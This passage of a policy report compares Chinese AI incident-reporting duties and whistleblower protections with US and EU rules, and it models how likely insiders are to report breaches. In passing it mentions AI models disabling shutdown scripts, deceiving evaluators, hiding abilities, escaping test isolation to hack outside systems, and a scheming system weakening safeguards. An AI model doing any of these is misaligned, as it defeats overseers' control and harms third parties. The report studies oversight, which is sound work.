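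The measures call for heavier penalties when a late, incomplete, false or concealed report leads to serious harm. They also allow officials to reduce or waive the penalty for a company that had taken reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. This leniency may matter more for AI, because a laboratory that has just lost control of an agent needs a reason to call the regulator before it knows how bad the damage is.

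### Vulnerabilities and other product risks

A company may also have to report a flaw that no one has exploited yet. Rules that three government departments issued in 2021 require providers of network products, both hardware and software, to report security vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes the other duties, which include checking the flaw, fixing it and telling users who need to act. The rules are still in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among China's current cybersecurity regulations.

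Under these rules, the provider of a product must report flaws in it to the ministry. A company that finds a flaw in a network it runs for itself must repair it, but the rules do not require it to tell the ministry. If an agent escaped through a flaw in a test environment that the laboratory had built for its own use, the laboratory would have to fix the flaw. If the flaw was in commercial software, the software's maker would have to report it within two days of learning of it.

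The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the provider has acted. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the flaw with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide whether to allow it. They also may not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in a domestic AI product could therefore break the law by showing it to a foreign evaluator such as METR. The overseas restriction prevents foreign hackers from learning about unrepaired flaws, but it also prevents independent experts abroad from checking whether the company has repaired them.

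Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law is broader. It requires providers of network products and services to act immediately when they discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", and to inform users and the authorities promptly. "Other risks" could cover some dangerous behaviour by a model, but the law does not define the term.

### Generative AI services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC.

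After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the content to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law imposes a similar duty on network operators when users publish prohibited material.

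These duties could alert the state to some frontier dangers. If a user asked a public chatbot for help with a nerve agent and received it, the provider would probably have to report both the answer and the user. But the measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a laboratory found in testing that its model gives expert help with weapons, it could keep using the model internally, and the measures would not require it to report the result.

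### What officials can order and what they publish

| Report | What officials can order | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident | Measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading | Warnings that officials consider relevant to the public; companies need not publish their reports |
| Vulnerability or product risk | Correction of a failure to fix or report it | Usually the flaw and its remedy, once the provider has acted |
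| Generative AI filing | Changes to a service that breaks the rules, or its suspension | The CAC's list of registered services |
| Prohibited content | An end to its transmission, and its deletion | No routine publication |

Provincial and national departments can also summon a company's legal representative or principal manager when they find a significant security risk, and the company must then make the changes the departments require. Police and security agencies can demand technical help from network operators when investigating crimes or protecting national security. Officials can use these powers well before a court case, so they need not prove that a company misled consumers or created a public nuisance before telling it to fix a problem.

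The state also controls most of the information that reaches the public. The CAC coordinates the release of cybersecurity warnings, and anyone else who publishes information about vulnerabilities or attacks must follow state rules. Officials must keep companies' trade secrets confidential. An outsider may therefore learn that an attack is under way without learning which laboratory's agent caused it.

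### Dangers that have caused no incident

None of these rules clearly requires a laboratory to report a dangerous ability that has caused no harm. Article 24 comes closest. A model that could copy itself onto other companies' servers would create an obvious cybersecurity risk, and a lawyer could argue that this fell under the article's "other risks" once the laboratory supplied the model to customers. The argument is weaker for a model that could help design a biological weapon, because that danger has little to do with network security.

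Article 24 also covers only a provider's products and services, which probably excludes a model still in the laboratory. It requires reports "in accordance with regulations", and the main regulations on the subject deal with vulnerabilities, such as a bug that lets an attacker into a system. They give no procedure for reporting that a model can deceive its testers or work on a pathogen. A cautious company might report such a result anyway, but one that didn't would have a good defence.

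Operators of critical infrastructure have a stricter duty. They must test the security of their networks at least once a year and submit the results to the department that protects their sector, even if nothing has gone wrong. A bank might therefore have to report the risks of connecting a model to its payment systems, while the model's developer would have no equivalent duty to report what the model could do.

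Article 56 also lets provincial and national departments require institutions and individuals to collect and report relevant information when the risk of a cybersecurity incident increases. Officials could use this power to learn about a frightening test result before an accident. But they would first need a reason to think the risk had increased, and the laboratory may be the only one that knows about the result.

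### Frameworks and commitments

China's official AI safety frameworks describe frontier dangers much more directly than its laws do. In September 2025, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The new version refined the earlier risk classification and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the framework as showing growing concern about the misuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

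TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced the previous version after a year, warns that models may seize permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. It mentions reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts and that others escaped isolation and broke into real external systems to improve their test scores. The last description closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The framework also criticises closed models because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit.

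Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. A laboratory that ignored it might face difficult questions at an inspection, even though ignoring it breaks no law.

The industry commitments of December 2024 are voluntary too. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about them. A company could keep all these promises without telling the state anything about a particular test.

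The most detailed Chinese treatment of frontier thresholds is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It recommends that developers add safeguards at "yellow lines", which give early warning of a danger, and suspend development or release at "red lines", which mark an unacceptable risk. Neither organization had the power to impose this on other laboratories.

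| Document | How it treats frontier danger | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Lists risks, including loss of control, and recommends precautions | No, though regulators may use the current version as a benchmark |
| Industry commitments (2024) | Promise safety teams, testing and greater openness | The signatories made a voluntary promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it |
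| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (2025) | Sets warning thresholds and red lines | No, unless a developer chooses to adopt it |

The Chinese reporting rules have no equivalent of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. If a Chinese laboratory adopted the Shanghai framework, crossed one of its red lines and continued anyway, its staff would know it had broken a limit, but the breach alone would not require the laboratory to report to the state.

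### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose a private laboratory in Shanghai is testing how well its new agent can hack. At 1 a.m. the agent gets out of the test environment, enters the servers of an online retailer in Zhejiang province and deletes records. Neither company runs critical infrastructure, and nobody notices the break-in that night.

**At 9 a.m.**, the retailer's engineers find the damage. They must start the company's emergency plan, limit the harm and work out the incident's grade. They estimate direct losses at RMB 8 million (about $1.2 million), which puts the incident in the "relatively significant" grade.

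**By 1 p.m.**, the retailer must report the break-in to Zhejiang's cyberspace office. It doesn't need to know by then that the intruder was an AI agent, and it can send clues about the attacker later. Because the break-in looks like a crime, the retailer must also tell the police promptly.

**By 2 p.m.**, the Zhejiang office would have to tell the CAC if the incident was major, assuming the office received the retailer's report at the last minute. For an incident of the lower grade, the measures set no deadline for passing the report on, so national officials might not hear about it that day.

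That afternoon, investigators trace the connection to Shanghai. They can require the laboratory to provide technical help and remove the danger, for example by shutting the agent down. Officials can also summon the laboratory's head and warn other companies if the agent may have entered their systems.

If the agent used an unknown flaw in the retailer's database software, the software's maker must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. The rules encourage the laboratory to report it too, but do not require it.

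**Within 30 days of finishing its response.** The retailer sends its summary to the Zhejiang office. The measures don't require anyone to publish it.

The laboratory's duty to report is less certain, because the definition of an incident leaves unclear whether the company whose network the attack came from must report it, or only the company that suffered the damage. Suppose the laboratory's night staff had discovered the escape at 3 a.m., six hours before the retailer did. If the duty applies to both companies, the laboratory would have had until 7 a.m. to tell Shanghai's cyberspace office. But it would have had to grade the incident without knowing the retailer's losses, and it could plausibly have decided that the damage was too small to report.

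The laboratory would also have to decide whether the break-in was a suspected crime. The law forbids intruding into other people's networks, and the police can fine an organisation up to RMB 1 million for an intrusion that is not serious enough to be a crime. It is unclear how they would treat an intrusion that no human ordered. The laboratory has a reason to call the police because they might be lenient, but its lawyers have a reason to wait if they are unsure whether it has committed an offence.

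If the agent had entered a power company's control system instead, the power company would have had to tell the police and the department that protects the energy sector by 10 a.m. For a major incident, that department would have had to tell the CAC and the police ministry by 10:30.

### The case for making the company report

The CAC argues that early reports help officials deal with incidents before the harm spreads. This argument is strong for fast-moving agents, because an agent that can attack hundreds of systems overnight could do great damage during the 15 days California normally gives a developer to report. The four-hour deadline won't stop the first break-in, but officials could warn the next targets the same day.

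A duty on the company also means that the engineer who finds the damage does not have to decide whether to tell the state, which they might be too frightened to do because of the personal risks. Reporting is part of the company's normal work, and the managers responsible can be fined if it isn't done. The authorities that receive the report can then demand a remedy, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services does not clearly have.

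The CAC also points out that compulsory incident reporting is common internationally, citing the United States, the European Union, Australia and India. China's loss threshold of RMB 5 million is less than a thousandth of SB 53's $1 billion, so it covers far more than catastrophes. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position might well have had to report the July attack if its losses had reached that threshold.

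### The company decides what counts

The main weakness is that the company must first decide whether an incident qualifies for reporting. Under the measures, as translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the company grades the incident itself when it learns of it. It decides how to estimate losses, whether leaked data was important, and when it knew enough for the reporting deadline to start running. Managers who want to avoid an investigation have a reason to choose the lowest plausible grade.

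If the retailer in the Shanghai example had estimated its losses at RMB 4 million, the incident would probably have been "general" and the measures would not have required a report, even though the agent would have escaped in the same way and posed the same danger to the next company. Losses are a reasonable measure of how urgently a victim needs help but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because a failed or unusually careful attack may cause almost no losses.

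The penalties have the same weakness because they increase mainly with the harm caused. A laboratory that hid an escape that damaged nothing would probably face at most an order to correct its conduct, a warning and a fine smaller than an engineer's monthly salary. A victim may expose an attack, as Hugging Face did, but misbehaviour that stays inside the laboratory has no outside victim to report it.

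Officials are trying to reduce this dependence on companies. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that the new framework combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, the CAC official Wang Zhiwei acknowledged an urgent need for regular professional testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have also started building a benchmark to evaluate models, though the benchmark's stated concerns include data leaks and false answers, which are far from the most dangerous failures.

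Spot checks could make concealment riskier if inspectors examined a laboratory's test records as well as its finished product. But inspectors would need to know which internal models exist, and laboratories have no clear duty to register a model that they never offer to the public. Without a tip from an insider, inspectors might not know that such a model exists.

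## How individuals report companies in China

An employee could tell inspectors about a model that a laboratory has hidden from them. Chinese officials have encouraged such reports in other industries for years, often by offering money. But no national reward scheme explicitly mentions AI safety, and an employee who discloses the same facts to anyone except the state risks punishment.

### The policy of 2019

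In September 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guiding opinion on how ministries and local governments should supervise companies after licensing them. Point 16 calls for systems for whistleblowers and "internal reporters", with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major hidden risks. It lists hidden risks separately from violations, so the policy could cover a danger that breaks no rule.

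A guiding opinion instructs officials but gives employees no right they can enforce in court. Each ministry had to write its own rules, so an employee's protection depends heavily on the industry. Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022) calls it a myth that China has no whistleblower protection, but describes the protection as underdeveloped. Finance and pharmaceuticals have moved ahead of other sectors, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*.

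### What insiders can earn

The market regulator, which polices food, medicines, industrial products and unfair competition, runs the broadest reward scheme. Since December 2021, a person who reports a major violation receives 5%, 3% or 1% of the fine, depending on how complete the evidence is. The maximum is 1 million yuan (about $148,000). The report must contain key evidence that officials did not already have, and it must lead to a penalty or a criminal prosecution.

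If the case ends without a fine, the person who reported it still receives at least 1,000 to 5,000 yuan, whereas the American securities programme pays nothing. Local officials may also pay insiders more than the standard rate, and some cities have specified how much more.

| Scheme | Who counts as an insider | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market regulation, national | People inside the offending company | 1–5% of the fine, or more if the local finance department agrees | In force since December 2021 |
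| Food companies, national | Current staff, people who left within the past year, and business contacts | 1–5% of the fine | Announced in September 2024 |
| Market regulation, Shanghai | People inside the offending company | Twice the standard reward | Issued in July 2025 |
| Market regulation, Beijing | Internal reporters | The standard reward plus a tenth | Draft, open for comment until 26 July 2026 |

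If an insider's evidence earns the top rate and the company is fined 2 million yuan, the standard reward would be 100,000 yuan. The insider would receive 200,000 yuan under Shanghai's measures and 110,000 yuan under the Beijing Municipal Government's draft. *China targets platform-economy risks in Beijing whistleblower revamp* (Li, 2026) reports that the Beijing draft is aimed partly at food delivery and online shopping, so these schemes are far from frontier AI even when they concern technology companies.

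The food rules define insiders in the most detail. Trivium China's *China announces rewards for food safety whistleblowers* (2024) lists the three groups in the table, which include suppliers and others who do business with the company. A February 2024 draft of the food notice also named temporary workers, and offered certificates and honorary titles to whistleblowers who agreed to publicity. A similar definition for AI would cover contract testers, whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

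Workplace safety officials pay for reports too. *Whistleblowers to get better rewards* (Hou, 2020) says that in 2020 they offered 15% of the fine, and the emergency management ministry proposed rewards of more than 300,000 yuan for insiders. In its 2023 guidance, the ministry asked local departments to accept safety reports by phone, letter, website and WeChat. Officials value insiders because their reports tend to be accurate and expert and reveal hazards that inspectors have trouble finding, according to Yunnan province's 2023 rules for state-owned companies.

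The government has also told companies to pay their own staff for reporting hazards internally. The deadline for setting up a scheme was June 2025 for dangerous industries such as mining and chemicals, and the end of 2025 for all others, according to Liu (2024) in Legal Daily. In Liaoning province, 7,529 companies had already set one up. An AI company should therefore have one too, but the policy concerns workplace accidents. An engineer could expect a reward for reporting a fire risk in a data centre's battery room, but probably not for reporting that a model can help design a virus.

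Offering large rewards doesn't guarantee many reports. Han (2024), in *The Art of Contract*, analysed the texts of provincial reward schemes for food safety and described them as widely praised but little used. Han found weaknesses in the credibility of the promises and the protection of personal information, which a higher reward percentage would not fix.

### Secrecy and retaliation

The market regulator's measures protect whistleblowers mainly by hiding who they are. An anonymous whistleblower who wants a reward chooses an identity code, agrees on a password with an official, and uses both to collect the money. Officials who leak a whistleblower's identity or tip off the company face discipline or prosecution. But the measures set no penalty for an employer that identifies a whistleblower and dismisses them.

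Other laws fill this gap in some industries. The Work Safety Law forbids employers from cutting workers' pay or ending their contracts for reporting safety problems. The Food Safety Law forbids companies from dismissing or otherwise retaliating against employees who report them. The Criminal Law makes it a crime for state officials to abuse their power to retaliate against whistleblowers, but this offence does not apply to managers at a private laboratory.

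An AI engineer whose report was about a model would probably have to rely on ordinary labour law. Unlike most American employers, Chinese employers can't dismiss staff at will. An employee who proves that a dismissal was unlawful can ask for the job back or for twice the normal severance pay, which is generally one month's wages for each year worked. After three years, the doubled payment would be six months' wages, but the law caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage, so a highly paid engineer would receive much less than six months' salary.

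An employer could still argue that it dismissed the engineer for copying confidential files, as OpenAI argued about its three researchers. SB 53 puts a heavy burden of proof on a company that makes this argument, but Chinese law has no equivalent for AI.

### The internet regulator's hotline

The channel closest to AI safety opened in June 2026, when the CAC began accepting public reports about AI through its 12377 hotline, website, app and social media accounts. The notice, translated in GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026), lists 14 categories of problem. Half concern content, such as impersonation, vulgar material and false information.

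The other half concern AI services themselves, and several could matter for frontier models:

- failure to register a large model;
- weak security and content filtering on an AI platform;
- unsafe training data, or data that someone has deliberately poisoned;
- poor security management of open-source models;
- use of AI for illegal activities.

An employee could report here that a company had launched a public chatbot without registering it, or that an open-source release had no safeguards against misuse. But none of the categories mentions a model that escapes control, deceives its testers or helps with weapons, although the official AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such dangers. A laboratory does not have to register a model that it only uses internally, so the first category would not cover such a model either.

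The notice addresses the general public and sets no closing date. It offers no reward and no special protection for insiders. The Cybersecurity Law does let anyone report conduct that endangers networks, and requires the authorities to keep the person's details confidential. The rules for generative AI give users of a service the right to complain about violations, but do not mention the employees who build it.

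The hotline mainly handles reports of harmful online content. In April 2026 the CAC's reporting centre, local offices and large websites received 16.861 million reports on subjects such as pornography, gambling and rumours, according to GMTEight's *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). The centre itself handled 453,000 of them, or about 15,000 a day. Xinhua's *今年8月全国受理网络违法和不良信息举报1946.4万件* (2025) shows a similar pattern in August 2025, when websites handled about 95% of the reports. An engineer's account of a failed safety evaluation would need a specialist reader, but at this volume it could easily go to someone trained to remove gambling advertisements.

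The reporting area supports a campaign that began on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Inspectors were to check for harmful content, and also whether large models had been registered as required and had safety review mechanisms. By July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved. So officials are willing to act against leading developers, but these totals don't show how many cases began with a tip from an employee.

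### The state security hotline

The Ministry of State Security runs a separate hotline, 12339, for reports of espionage and other threats to national security. Under rules it issued in 2022, it pays up to 10,000 yuan for a modest contribution and more than 100,000 yuan for an exceptional one. People who face danger because of their report can ask for protection for themselves and their close relatives.

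The ministry's reporting line is the right channel for an employee who saw a colleague copying model weights for a foreign government. It is much less suited to reports that a company is building something dangerous without foreign involvement. The ministry might take an interest in a model able to attack power stations, but an engineer who reported one would be asking an intelligence service to decide whether a laboratory's test was adequate.

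The channels open to an AI employee therefore depend on what the employee has found.

| What the employee knows | Where to report it | Is there a reward? | Does a law forbid the employer to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's public chatbot is not registered | CAC, 12377 | None announced | No specific ban |
| A data centre has a serious fire hazard | The company's own scheme or the emergency management department | Yes | Yes, the Work Safety Law |
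| Someone is passing model weights to a foreign government | State security, 12339 | Yes | No specific ban, but the state may protect the person's safety |
| An internal model deceived its testers | No channel made for the purpose, though the CAC is the likeliest | None announced | No specific ban |

Companies listed on mainland stock exchanges also answer to the securities regulator, which proposed new whistleblower rules in September 2025. According to the regulator's explanation, the draft would limit rewards to cases with fines of at least 1 million yuan, up from 100,000. An insider could report to the regulator if the company had lied to investors about a model, much as OpenAI's whistleblowers went to the American securities regulator about their contracts.

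### Why the recipient matters

New Trade Secret Protection Provisions, in force since 1 June 2026, specify what employees may do with confidential information. Algorithms, data and code can be trade secrets, as can failed experiments that have commercial value. A company might argue that a failed safety test qualifies.

Article 15 makes an exception for people who lawfully give trade secrets to state bodies to expose crimes, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. Such disclosures "generally do not constitute" infringement, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026). On this point, Chinese law is broader than US federal immunity, which covers only suspected violations of law. A Chinese engineer who warned officials about a lawful but dangerous model could rely on the public-interest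 ground.

The exception does not cover disclosures to journalists, foreign evaluators or the public. Suppose the engineer has a file showing that a model hid its abilities during a test. Sending it to the CAC would generally be lawful. If the engineer sent it to a newspaper instead, the market regulator could fine the engineer 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, including those that harm national interests. The newspaper could also be liable if it should have known that the file was secret. The truth of the file's contents would not be a defence.

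Two other bodies of law make publication riskier. The State Secrets Law covers secrets in science and technology, and secrecy officials decide unclear cases. An employee at a laboratory with military or government contracts may therefore not know whether a test result is a state secret. Giving state secrets or "intelligence" to an overseas organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and the gravest cases can bring life imprisonment or the death penalty. Courts can treat unpublished information about national security as intelligence even if nobody has classified it, so a Chinese researcher who talked to an overseas organisation, as Korbak did to METR, would take a far greater risk than he did. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal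 confidential information.

Rumour laws apply when officials consider a statement false. Police can detain someone for up to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours that disturb public order. Knowingly spreading false reports of a disaster or epidemic can bring up to three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious. Someone who makes an honest mistake should be safe under these definitions, but the police make the first decision, often before anyone knows the facts.

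Non-compete agreements make it harder to find new work after losing a job, although they do not forbid anyone to speak. Chinese employers can bar senior staff and others who know trade secrets from working for a competitor for up to two years, if they pay monthly compensation. A safety researcher who resigned over a dangerous model might have to leave the field for two years.

The government has a coherent reason for rewarding private reports to officials and punishing public disclosures. Officials who receive a report privately can check it, keep technical details from competitors and foreign intelligence services, and avoid a panic if it turns out to be wrong. They can also keep it from the public permanently. The State Council's 2019 opinion calls for the media to expose typical cases and deter offenders, but an employee who goes to the press before the authorities have acted has no protection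 under these rules.

### Li Wenliang and Zhang Jixian

In the early weeks of the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, two doctors passed on similar facts by different routes. Zhang Jixian, who worked at a provincial hospital, noticed unusual lung scans in a family of patients and told the hospital on 27 December 2019. The hospital informed the district's disease control centre. In February 2020 the province gave Zhang a merit award.

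On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at another Wuhan hospital, told a private chat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS. Li asked them to warn their families but not to spread the message further. Screenshots showing Li's name soon circulated. On 3 January 2020 the police accused Li of making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed social order, and had Li sign a reprimand.

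The message was wrong in one respect, since it identified the disease as SARS when the cause was a closely related new virus. The mistake was reasonable, because a laboratory report had named the SARS coronavirus. An honest engineer could make a similar mistake when describing a model that nobody yet understands.

Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. After widespread public grief and anger, the National Supervisory Commission, which investigates officials, sent a team to Wuhan. On 19 March it concluded that the reprimand had been improper and that the police had not followed correct procedure. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand that day, 11 weeks after issuing it, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers.

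The comparison is imperfect because Zhang had treated the patients and could report what the scans showed, while Li was passing on other people's findings. The official channel also didn't work smoothly after Zhang's report. China had built a national system after the SARS epidemic so that hospitals could alert Beijing directly, but The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system.

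### The accusations against Huawei's Pangu team

On 4 July 2025 an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a statistical analysis of Pangu Pro, a language model that Huawei had just released for anyone to download. Posting publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, the account argued that Pangu Pro resembled Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 too closely for coincidence. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that it had developed the model independently and had respected the licences of the open-source code it used.

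On 6 July another anonymous author, who claimed to work on the Pangu team, posted a long account on GitHub. The author alleged that colleagues under pressure to catch up had copied models from competitors, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and presented them as Huawei's own. Readers could not confirm that the author worked on the team. Outside researchers could examine the model Huawei had released, but not the internal decisions the author described.

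The case is only indirect evidence about safety reporting, because copying a rival's model does not endanger the public. But it shows why an insider might avoid the state's channels. The CAC's AI reporting area did not exist yet, and copying fits none of its categories except perhaps a vague one for violations by AI products. The author could have complained to the market regulator about false advertising, but Huawei is one of China's most important technology companies, and the author might have doubted that officials would want to embarrass it. A post on a foreign website reached other engineers within hours.

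No employee of a Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have reported a dangerous frontier model through an official channel in 2026. There may have been little to report, employees may have stayed silent, or officials may have dealt with reports privately. Outsiders can't tell which, because the system keeps successful reports secret.

### Can the state's channels suffice?

The strength of China's arrangement is that officials who receive a report can order changes without going to court, while in California a protected warning about a danger that breaks no law may reach no agency with clear power to act. If the CAC takes a Chinese engineer's warning seriously, the engineer doesn't need public pressure to make the company listen. National leaders also have good reason to want to know about a model that its developer can't control.

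Reports often pass through people who would be hurt by the news. A local government may depend on a laboratory for tax revenue and prestige, and local officials may fear blame for having missed a danger. In Wuhan, such incentives seem to have delayed information about COVID-19, even though the disease was certain to become visible within weeks. A model's ability could stay hidden for years, so officials who ignored a report about it would be less likely to be caught.

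An employee can bypass local officials by using the national hotline, and the 2026 campaign suggests that the CAC will act against famous companies. But the CAC acted mainly on registration and content violations, which are easy to see. If it ignores a warning about a dangerous model, the employee has no protected way to tell anyone outside the state, unlike an employee covered by the EU directive. In Li's case, public anger led to the inquiry, rather than a report through an official channel.

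China could improve its official reporting route without letting employees go to the press. In July 2026 its planning agency said it was speeding up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could adopt the food sector's broad definition of an insider and its ban on retaliation, and name an office with the expertise to judge a failed safety test. It would also need to reward warnings, not only reports that lead to fines. A laboratory that hid a harmless escape might be fined as little as 10,000 yuan, and a 5% reward would be 500 yuan. Even the minimum reward of 5,000 yuan (about $740) would be little compensation for risking a career.

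## Which breaches each system can detect

Legal protection and rewards make each insider a little more likely to report. How much that helps depends on how many insiders know of the breach. If n people know of it and each reports with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a breach independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87% when 200 people know and 10% when 10 people know. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the individual chance of reporting at a frontier developer. The same formula applies to a laboratory in San Francisco or Shanghai, but laws, rewards and fear affect how likely each person is to report, and the way a company divides up its work affects how many people know.

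Shared fear makes insiders' decisions correlated, which matters most in large groups. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of frightening its whole staff into silence, and otherwise each person reports with probability 2%. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 200 people is 49%, compared with 87% if they decided independently. For 10 people, the difference is negligible. Officials must also understand the report and act on it. If they do so half the time, about a quarter of the breaches that 200 people know about would have consequences.

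Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p, the chance per person per year of a leak, from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimate was about four in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the FBI rate, a group of 200 people would have about a 5% chance of a leak each year.

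These rates are far below 1%, partly because Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret. The PRISM figure assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew. The FBI figure assumes 500 people, and counting only the 28 hair analysts would raise the rate to about 0.4% a year. But Grimes included only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower the average. The true rate for insiders in general could therefore be higher or lower.

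The rate also varies with what an insider stands to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", that a secret is hard to keep when people lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. An engineer with a protected route to a regulator may therefore report a breach that a colleague with unvested shares and a work visa would keep quiet about.

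### Six breaches compared

The table compares who would know of six kinds of breach, where they could report it, and what could get in the way.

| Breach | Who would know | United States and EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety claims | Safety testers, managers and the people who write public statements | California's Attorney General, the SEC or the EU's AI Office. Ambiguous wording may leave insiders unsure whether a claim is false. | The CAC, or the market or securities regulator. The CAC's hotline has no category for frontier safety tests. |
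| Concealed incident | Engineers who handled it, security staff, lawyers and any outside victim | California's Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General. Companies need not report many escapes that hurt nobody. | The provincial cyberspace office, the police or the CAC. The company grades the incident and may call it too small to report. |
| Release of a model with known dangerous abilities | Testers, safety staff, the launch team and executives | The Attorney General, a federal agency or the AI Office. US agencies have no clear power to stop a lawful release. | The CAC, which can suspend a public service. No specific law protects the employee from retaliation. |
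| Misconduct by AI agents that no person noticed | Nobody inside, though a victim may find out | No insider can report it. A victim may tell the company, the police or the press. | No insider can report it. A victim must tell the state if its losses are large enough. |
| Secret project known to a few | Selected researchers, executives and security staff, and perhaps suppliers | The Attorney General or a federal agency. Leaders can choose loyal staff and guess who talked. | The CAC or the Ministry of State Security. Leaders have the same advantages, and laboratories need not register internal models. |
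| Breach ordered by the state | Officials and selected researchers | Inspectors general and congressional committees. Secrecy law closes most other routes. | A higher or separate part of the state, if it was not involved. Secrecy law punishes disclosure to most others. |

Western systems are probably better at detecting false safety claims. An insider can compare a company's published claims with its test results, and California law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Chinese law does not require a laboratory to publish a safety framework, so there are fewer claims an insider could expose as false.

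China's system is better able to detect a concealed incident with an outside victim, because a victim with large enough losses must report within hours and officials can then trace the attack. Both systems would often miss an incident that stayed inside the laboratory and hurt nobody, because their reporting duties depend largely on harm.

A release involves many people, so someone is fairly likely to object. American officials are more likely than Chinese officials to receive a protected warning, at least if the danger meets the relevant state's threshold. But the CAC could suspend the service the same week, while an American agency might be unable to stop the release. The EU is best equipped to handle this breach, since its law protects a wide range of insiders and the European Commission can restrict the model.

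### Misconduct that nobody noticed

If nobody knows of a breach, n is zero and nobody can report it, however large the reward. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Many of the most worrying failures would have no outside victim to notice them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers a developer that unknowingly uses a scheming system (one that covertly pursues its own goals) to automate research or even replace its safety researchers. Such a system could weaken the next model's safeguards without damaging any other company's network.

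People can still report that monitoring is missing, as two OpenAI employees did months before the attack on Hugging Face. A law requiring monitoring would make such a warning a report of a breach, whether or not the company had promised to monitor its agents.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing prohibited AI research, and favours having AI review the code and model output of developers the authorities already know about. The AI could protect trade secrets by reporting only findings relevant to compliance. But inspectors would have to confirm that the developer submits all its code, and that the AI is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the checks. An insider could reveal code that the company had withheld from review.

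### Automated research and small secret projects

Developing frontier AI has so far taken many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, counts the contributors named in developers' papers on three well-known models or model families. The next table applies the detection formula to two of these counts and to a hypothetical team of ten, on the generous assumption that every contributor would know of the breach.

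| Who knows | Number | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small secret team | 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Core contributors to GPT-4 | 85 | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| All named contributors to GPT-4 | 287 | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| All named contributors to Gemini | 1,254 | 71% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

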